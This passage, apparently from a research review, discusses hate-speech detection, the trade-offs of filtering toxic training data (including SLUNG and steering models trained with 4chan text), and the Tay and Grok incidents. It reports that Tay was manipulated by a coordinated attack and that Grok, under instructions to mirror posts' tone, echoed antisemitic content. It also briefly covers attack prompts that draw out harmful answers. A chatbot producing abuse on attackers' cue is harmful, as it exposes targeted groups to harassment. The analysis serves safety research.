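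Two communities may use the same slur equally often, one as a term of affection and the other as an insult. Averaging each community's posts makes the word look ordinary in both, which is right for the first and wrong for the second. Membership data could separate the communities if their members otherwise spend their time in very different places. Wloch and colleagues claim this strength for their design, which is meant to distinguish a support group from a hate group even if they share a vocabulary.

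But membership is itself a form of association. The model represents a community by where its members go, then uses that representation to assess comments posted there. Someone who joined r/TumblrInAction to argue with the regulars would share the community's embedding with them.

Wloch and colleagues reply that the community mainly affects borderline comments. If so, that would rule out the crudest kind of guilt by association. But harmless people are most at risk when their comments are borderline, because the text gives little evidence that they are harmless and the community can determine the outcome.

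### Judging comments or judging users

Mishra and colleagues prefer judging comments, so that past abuse does not shut people out of conversations in which they could make amends.

The best argument for judging users is that a few of them do much of the harm. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Demos, a British think tank, which found that 6% of users sent half of the Islamophobic tweets it identified. Judging users could also help a platform catch sustained harassment.

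Mishra and colleagues doubt that removing individual comments works when a whole community shares an abusive view. Members want one another's approval, and they may adopt the group's beliefs because they lack better information. The researchers propose explaining which stereotype lies behind a comment and pointing to reliable sources that contradict it, but they do not show that this would persuade a committed group.

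The concentration of abuse among some users justifies looking at users, but not punishing them automatically, because the best model above would often be wrong on an ordinary platform. A platform could use user scores to decide whose posts human moderators read first, and base penalties only on what those posts contain.

Even this would treat people with hateful neighbours unequally. Suppose two users each write one post that breaks the rules. If moderators read all of the first user's posts and a tenth of the second's, the first is ten times as likely to face a penalty. The platform could reduce this problem by also reviewing a random sample of everyone's posts.

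### False reports and visible profiles

Outsiders who can tell which users or communities a detector is biased against can exploit that bias. Mishra and colleagues warn that people who notice the detector tends to uphold reports against a particular community may report that community's harmless comments because they disagree with them. If the platform later trains on those decisions, each successful false report will make the next more likely to succeed.

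Keeping the system secret is the obvious defence, but people cannot challenge a judgement they do not know about. Secrecy may also fail, since anyone who files enough reports can see which ones work. Chance and Chang add a practical argument for openness. The two systems they could not steer with better definitions were also the two with the least visible decision criteria.

A platform can publish its policy and its error rates for different groups, and explain each decision to the person affected, without revealing how it scores other users. By contrast, Wloch and colleagues propose a "nutrition label" that would show people how healthy a community is before they join, which they prefer to stronger censorship. The label could help someone avoid a group that encourages self-harm, but it would also show hostile outsiders which communities the model rates as unhealthy.

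### Privacy

Profiles built from a social graph can contain information about people's habits, beliefs and roles in a community. Mishra and colleagues warn that publishing the profiles, or even the trained models, could let others identify users and expose these details. Deleting one's own posts would offer limited protection, because other people's ties and posts also shape the profile.

Ahmed and colleagues argue, by contrast, that graphs can protect privacy. A detector that learns context from ties does not need a database of users' races, so the platform collects and stores less sensitive information. This is a benefit if the alternative is to ask everyone for their race, but ties can also reveal traits that nobody gave the model, as they did with region on Pokec.

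A platform needs some information about users' ethnicity and dialect to check for bias. Ahmed and colleagues had to infer which users were African-American before they could compare false positive rates, and the users had no say in it. A platform could instead ask a sample of volunteers to state their ethnicity and dialect, and use their answers only to measure the detector's errors, not to train it. Volunteers may differ from other users, but their own answers would be a better basis for an audit than guesses from their tweets.

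## When learned abuse is wanted: recognising it and producing it

A detector that flags Eli's polite sentence about teachers of a certain religion must have learned something about how people express that prejudice. The same knowledge could help another model write more sentences like Eli's.

### Representing, recognising and producing

A model represents abuse if its internal numbers differ between abusive and harmless text, so that a simple classifier, often called a probe, can use them to tell the two apart. It recognises abuse if its own output is a label or score that identifies abusive text. It produces abuse if it writes such text. (A recommender can also spread abuse without writing anything.)

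A model can represent abuse internally without being able to recognise or produce it. ConGraT's text encoder outputs only embeddings, so even if they represent abuse, the encoder can't label or write it until someone adds a classifier or trains it to generate text. A chatbot's internal representations may separate insults from jokes even though it answers wrongly when a user asks which is which.

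Producing and recognising abuse draw on much of the same knowledge. Suppose a language model estimates that a sentence is 20 times as likely to appear in a hostile community's posts as in everyone else's. If 1% of posts come from that community, the chance that the sentence came from there rises from 1% to about 17%. A model that predicts abusive posts well therefore has information that would help detect them. But a model that detects abuse can't necessarily write it, because some classifiers output only a score.

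### Four hard cases

A moderation classifier needs to represent and recognise abuse, but not write it. Its mistakes hurt people who lose harmless posts and people whose harassers it misses.

A chat assistant is harder to judge because it writes. If Ana pastes Dev's post into a chat and asks whether it is an insult, the assistant has to recognise the hostility and may need to quote the words to explain them, but it should not insult Ana. A complete ban on abusive words would go too far, because a court interpreter needs an accurate translation of a threat and a novelist may want a bigoted character to sound bigoted.

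Models sometimes need to produce abuse. For example, a platform might want to test a new way of ranking replies on simulated users before it affects real ones. If the simulated users are always polite, every design will look safe. They also need to be abusive about as often as real users. Kumar and colleagues classed 0.8% of Reddit comments as toxic, so simulated users who insulted someone in every tenth comment would mislead the platform too. If the simulation left out attacks on a small religious group, the platform might adopt a design that exposes the group's members to abuse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suggest that excluding some kinds of training data could have unintended consequences for role-play and simulated people, though they did not test either use.

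The last case is a detector that copies its annotators' prejudice. Suppose annotators read 100 harmless posts in a minority dialect and wrongly label 20 as abusive. A detector that reproduces every label looks perfect when researchers test it against those labels, but its false positive rate on these posts is 20%. It recognises what the annotators disliked, which is only partly abuse. Perspective API has a milder form of this problem. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) points out that it labels some neutral text as toxic and that its training data reflects its annotators' values. A sociologist studying the annotators might want a detector that copies their prejudice, but a platform should not, because speakers of the dialect would bear nearly all the errors.

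Whether learned abuse is wanted therefore depends on how the system is used. A score in a moderator's queue does less harm than an insult sent to a person. Producing insults can be justified by the purpose, as in a closed simulation, but the same words would be harassment if the simulated users posted them to real people. A system that works well on average may still be unacceptable if one group bears most of its errors.

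### Filtering toxic text or keeping it

These uses give developers conflicting reasons to keep or filter out toxic training data. A language model learns to predict its training text, so training on toxic text teaches it to produce more. Later training may only hide this tendency. Li and colleagues cite research which found that methods for making a finished model less toxic bypass the mechanism behind toxic output without removing it.

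Filtering may also reduce group bias. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), 3.39% of the sentences in a small training corpus were toxic or hateful. Removing them significantly reduced the model's bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much, so the benefit came from removing toxicity rather than shrinking the corpus. The experiment was well controlled, but the model was small, and bias measured inside a language model is a poor guide to its errors in use.

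A developer could also rewrite toxic passages instead of deleting them. In the same experiment, a larger language model rewrote the toxic sentences while preserving their meaning. Performance improved slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the larger model's own biases entered the corpus. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) applies a more elaborate rewriting method to the training data of models with up to 7 billion parameters.

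People who favour keeping toxic text in training data argue that a model needs examples of abuse to recognise it. They also point out that filters make mistakes. Longpre and colleagues cite two 2021 studies of C4, a large collection of web text. Dodge and colleagues found that little English text from American minority communities remained after filtering, and recommended against filtering. Luccioni and Viviano found that the dataset still contained hate speech, and recommended stricter filters. Filtering can remove minority communities' text and miss hate speech in the same dataset, as moderation can on a platform.

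When Longpre and colleagues published their study in 2023, developers routinely filtered their training data but rarely documented why or what difference it made. To measure the difference, the researchers trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 and the Pile, another large collection, removing documents that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective API. They then trained each model further on four tests of toxicity detection, and separately measured how often the models wrote toxic text.

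The table shows results for C4, as percentage changes from the model trained on all of it.

| Text removed | Data left | Recognition | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic text (score below 0.06) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
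| Any document with a word from a list of "bad words" | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

Stricter filtering reduced models' ability both to recognise toxic text and to produce it, and removing the least toxic text increased both. Longpre and colleagues advised developers to put recognition first, because other methods could curb toxic output after training. But their results could also support a moderate filter, since removing text that scored above 0.5 for toxicity cut toxic generation by about a third and recognition by less than 2%.

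The loss was larger on difficult examples than the averages suggest. With the strictest filter, the score on one set of deliberately difficult hate speech fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on an easier test of offensiveness fell only from 91.2 to 89.4. The reductions in toxic generation may also be somewhat overstated. Perspective API was used both to filter the data and to score the models' output, so the models may have learned to avoid the wording it penalises more than they learned to avoid abuse.

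Filtering at the strictest threshold also lowered average performance on general question answering by 2.7%, though the loss may have come from having less data of any kind. When the researchers removed one category of text from the Pile at a time, removing books reduced toxic generation most, by 6.2%. Removing the category that included chat logs and emails made almost no difference, but that category was only about 1% of the data and contained no large social network.

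### SLUNG: toxic text as context

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried to avoid this trade-off with SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), a method that changes the training loss.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving each token a high probability based on the tokens before it. SLUNG keeps toxic tokens in the text but does not reward the model for predicting them. Suppose a training document reads: "Nobody cares about your damn river. Please stop insulting the volunteers." The method works as follows:

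1. A toxicity classifier scores each sentence. It gives the first a high score, so all the tokens in that sentence count as high-risk.
2. The model processes the whole document, including the first sentence.
3. Training rewards the model for predicting the second sentence, but not the first.
4. The first sentence makes "insulting" more likely in the second. To predict that word well, the model must extract from the first sentence that someone is being hostile.

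The loss for a document is

L = −Σᵢ [lᵢ × f(xᵢ) + (1 − lᵢ) × log p(xᵢ)]

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the i-th token after processing all the earlier ones. The label lᵢ is 1 for a high-risk token and 0 for any other, so low-risk tokens keep the ordinary loss. The function f determines what happens to high-risk tokens, and the researchers tested two versions of it:

- Masked SLUNG sets f(xᵢ) = 0, so the model's probability for a toxic token has no effect on the loss.
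- Unlikelihood SLUNG sets f(xᵢ) = log(1 − p(xᵢ)), which penalises the model for giving a toxic token a high probability.

The table shows the loss from one toxic token at two probabilities.

| Training method | Probability 0.2 | Probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.61 | 4.61 |
| Masked SLUNG | 0 | 0 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Ordinary training lowers the loss by making the toxic token more likely, while the unlikelihood version lowers it by making the token less likely. The masked version doesn't push the token's probability in either direction.

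Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on OLMo 1B, an open language model whose developers had heavily filtered its training data for toxicity. They repeated about the last 4 billion tokens of its training, replacing some of the documents with Reddit documents that had failed the original toxicity filter. These contained about 212 million tokens, roughly 5% of the total. Of these tokens, 97 million were in sentences the classifier rated not toxic, 81 million in sentences it rated possibly toxic and 34 million in sentences it rated definitely toxic.

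The masked version ignored the loss on both the possibly and the definitely toxic tokens. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic tokens, because penalising the possibly toxic ones slightly damaged the model. The researchers compared both versions with the original OLMo, a model trained normally on all the Reddit text, and a model trained only on the harmless sentences from that text. They trained each new model three times.

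They measured generation by having the models continue 2,000 unfinished texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing toxic output, and scoring the results with Perspective API. They measured understanding by training probes on the models' internal numbers to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. The model trained in the ordinary way on toxic Reddit text wrote far more toxic continuations than any other. The original OLMo wrote the fewest but scored worst on understanding. Both versions of SLUNG scored better on understanding than the model trained in the ordinary way on the same text, without its rise in toxic output.

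Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve understanding, so the gain came from the toxic text and not just from more exposure to Reddit's style. Instruction tuning, which trained every model on 150,000 examples of following instructions, improved understanding in all of them, and the two SLUNG versions still offered the best combinations of high understanding and low toxicity.

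In a shorter test with 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, adding more toxic text kept improving the masked model's understanding. Its output also became more toxic, but much less so than under ordinary training. SLUNG therefore weakens the link between understanding and generation but doesn't eliminate it.

The separation is clearer in a second experiment, in which Wang and colleagues trained OLMo on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as high-risk. After ordinary training, the model used a name in 34.3% of its answers and got 28.2% of them fully right. With masked SLUNG, it used a name in 4.1% and got 20.8% fully right. It had learned many facts about people it rarely named, though fewer than with ordinary training.

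The probes measure how well a model represents toxicity, not how well the model recognises it. The unlikelihood version was also worse than the masked version at predicting harmless Reddit posts (perplexity 17.91 compared with 17.14). Penalising toxic posts apparently pushed the model away from Reddit's ordinary language as well. If the toxicity classifier wrongly flagged posts in a minority dialect, the same penalty could train the model away from that dialect.

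### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li and colleagues took a different approach. They let a model learn to produce toxic text and then tried to suppress it. Their reasoning concerns how a network stores concepts. It has more concepts to store than internal numbers to store them in, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

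Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Each v is a direction of length 1 in the network's internal space. Suppose the directions for toxicity and religion have an overlap of 0.8. Moving the network's state one unit away from toxicity then also moves it 0.8 units along the direction for religion, which could damage harmless text about religion. An overlap of 0.4 would halve this side effect. In a toy network storing 12 patterns in four dimensions, Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern became less entangled as they added examples of it, and they expected the same for toxicity.

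The researchers trained models with the OLMo 1B design on C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They kept the amount of clean C4 text the same for every model. Each model trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, and they trained each one twice.

As Li and colleagues expected, models trained on more 4chan text were better at recognising toxic statements when asked. Toxicity also became easier to detect inside the model. They trained a probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the parts of the network that combine information from different words. With 25% 4chan text, the probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher than with no 4chan text. This average gain is small, but more heads reached high accuracy, and those are the heads useful for controlling the model.

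The researchers then used steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it writes. In simplified form, it replaces a head's output h with

h′ = h − α × v

where v is the direction for toxicity and α is the strength of the change. They steered the 30 most suitable heads at three strengths. In the table, toxicity runs from 0 to 100 and comes from Perspective API. Toxigen is a set of texts about 13 minority groups. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

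| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, Toxigen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
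| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but when both were steered with the same strength, it was less toxic on both tests.

Steering damaged the 4chan model more, so comparing the two models at equal strength is not quite fair. The clean model with strong steering and the 4chan model with medium steering are better matched, with losses of 2.88 and 2.85. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). The results with weak steering are better evidence for the 4chan data. The weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic on both tests than the clean model with medium steering, and its loss was also lower.

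The benefit of adding 4chan text peaked at about 10%. With more 4chan text, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues warn that the best proportion will differ for other models, and they do not recommend 25%.

The pattern also appeared without steering. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the clean model scored 29.67 for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and the model with 10% 4chan text scored 13.02. After ordinary training on good answers, the scores were much closer, at 28.00 and 25.78. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts optimised to draw out harmful answers. With strong steering, 46% of 200 attacks succeeded against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a gap that could be due to chance.

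This approach leaves a risk that SLUNG tries to avoid. Anyone who runs the model without steering gets a more toxic model than one trained on clean data. A company that keeps control of its model might accept that risk, but a developer who publishes the weights cannot make others use the steering.

### Later tests with more data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, more than 20 times as much text as Li and colleagues used. One model trained only on safe text. The others also trained on altered versions of harmful text, starting at the beginning of training or after 20% or 60% of it. Some versions explained why the original was harmful, and others presented it as a request and a refusal.

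With ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe before any instruction tuning. Introducing the altered text partway through training worked best, but introducing it earlier made safe and unsafe text easier to separate inside the model, especially if training also marked harmful passages with a special tag. A modified generation method could use that tag to drop continuations likely to be harmful, and it worked best when the tags were present from the start of training.

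These results are consistent with Li and colleagues' view that removing all harmful text can backfire. But the tests mostly measured whether models complied with harmful requests, which is not the same as writing hate speech. The models trained on altered text were also explicitly taught to refuse, so their advantage is not evidence for keeping abusive posts unaltered.

Filtering seems to work better when the aim is to remove a body of knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. One method leaves medical tokens in the text but ignores the loss on them, as masked SLUNG does with toxic tokens. Another replaces them with a placeholder. Replacing tokens made the largest model as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000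 times less computing power. Removing whole documents made it only as poor as an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less.

The model with replaced tokens also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered one, which seems to contradict the finding that filtering harms recognition. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model with no medical training can refuse whenever it meets unfamiliar vocabulary. Toxic text rarely contains such vocabulary, because most of its words also appear in harmless sentences. Eli's sentence contains only ordinary words, so a model would need to have learned how people use them to exclude others. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, which supports this explanation.

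*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri and Duchi, 2026) found that large enough models with enough training did best with no filter. The study looked at low-quality and irrelevant text, so its result supports keeping more data for general ability but does not show that doing so would make models write less abuse.

The models in these experiments are very small by 2026 standards. A larger model might need fewer examples to recognise abuse, which would weaken the case for keeping toxic text. It might also learn to produce abuse from the few examples that a filter missed.

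### Adding social ties

All of these experiments used text alone. A social graph makes filtering harder, because removing a post does not remove its author's ties. If a developer deleted Dev's and Eli's posts from the message board, the two would still be neighbours in the graph. A joint model could still give them similar embeddings, but it would no longer have the text that explains what they have in common.

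SLUNG would not transfer directly to ConGraT, because ConGraT's main training matches posts to authors and does not train the model to write. It could apply at the later stage, when Brannon and colleagues trained the text encoder to predict words. GASTON is a closer fit, because part of its training reconstructs the embeddings of hidden posts from the surrounding graph. A developer could leave abusive posts in the graph as context but never train the model to reconstruct them. This would remove the direct reward for predicting that a hostile community's next post will be hostile. The model might still learn the association from the community's harmless posts or its overlap with other hostile communities, so an experiment would be needed to measure how much the change helps.

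### Tay, Grok and abuse in the context

Abusive posts can affect a language model's output through the weights it learned in training or through its context, the text it processes just before answering. Two well-known chatbots show why the difference matters.

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 as an entertainment chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. It soon posted racist and sexist messages. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) attributes this to a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability within 24 hours of the launch, despite filters and earlier stress tests. People often describe Tay as a bot that learned racism from Twitter, and Microsoft did expect it to improve through conversation. On Tay's website, the company promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

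But Microsoft did not explain the vulnerability or say whether the attack changed the model. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as first parroting hostile messages and then generating its own. Parroting requires no learning, because a bot can repeat a message without storing it. The later posts could have come from updated weights, stored conversations or the context of each exchange. Microsoft's account shows that users sent Tay abusive messages after its release, so the case is weak evidence about what models learn from their original training data.

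On July 8, 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to users on X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI's apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), attributed this to outdated code in an update that was active for 16 hours. It said the code was "independent of the underlying language model" and made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. In another part of the statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI identified the instructions responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to "reflect that in your response".

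On this account, Grok copied hostility from posts in its context because its instructions called for it. If so, removing the code would stop it without new training. But other statements suggest that training may also have contributed. xAI had earlier referred to updating the model "where training could be improved", CBS News reported. According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, Musk wrote on July 12 that hours of work on the instructions had not solved the problem because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), a fact-checker judged that both the training and the material Grok drew on probably played a role.

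To separate the two causes, researchers could give the same model the July instructions, once with hostile posts in its context and once with polite posts on the same subject. If it wrote abuse only after the hostile posts, the context would be the trigger. If it also wrote abuse after the polite ones, it must have learned the abuse in training or taken it from the instructions. Repeating the test with neutral instructions, and with a model trained without posts from X, would show how much the instructions and the training data each contributed.

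Filtering abuse out of the training data would not reliably stop a model from copying it from a prompt. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still repeated medical terms from the questions they were given, though they almost always used the terms wrongly. A chatbot trained without abuse could likewise repeat a slur from the post it was answering, and might be less able to recognise it as a slur.
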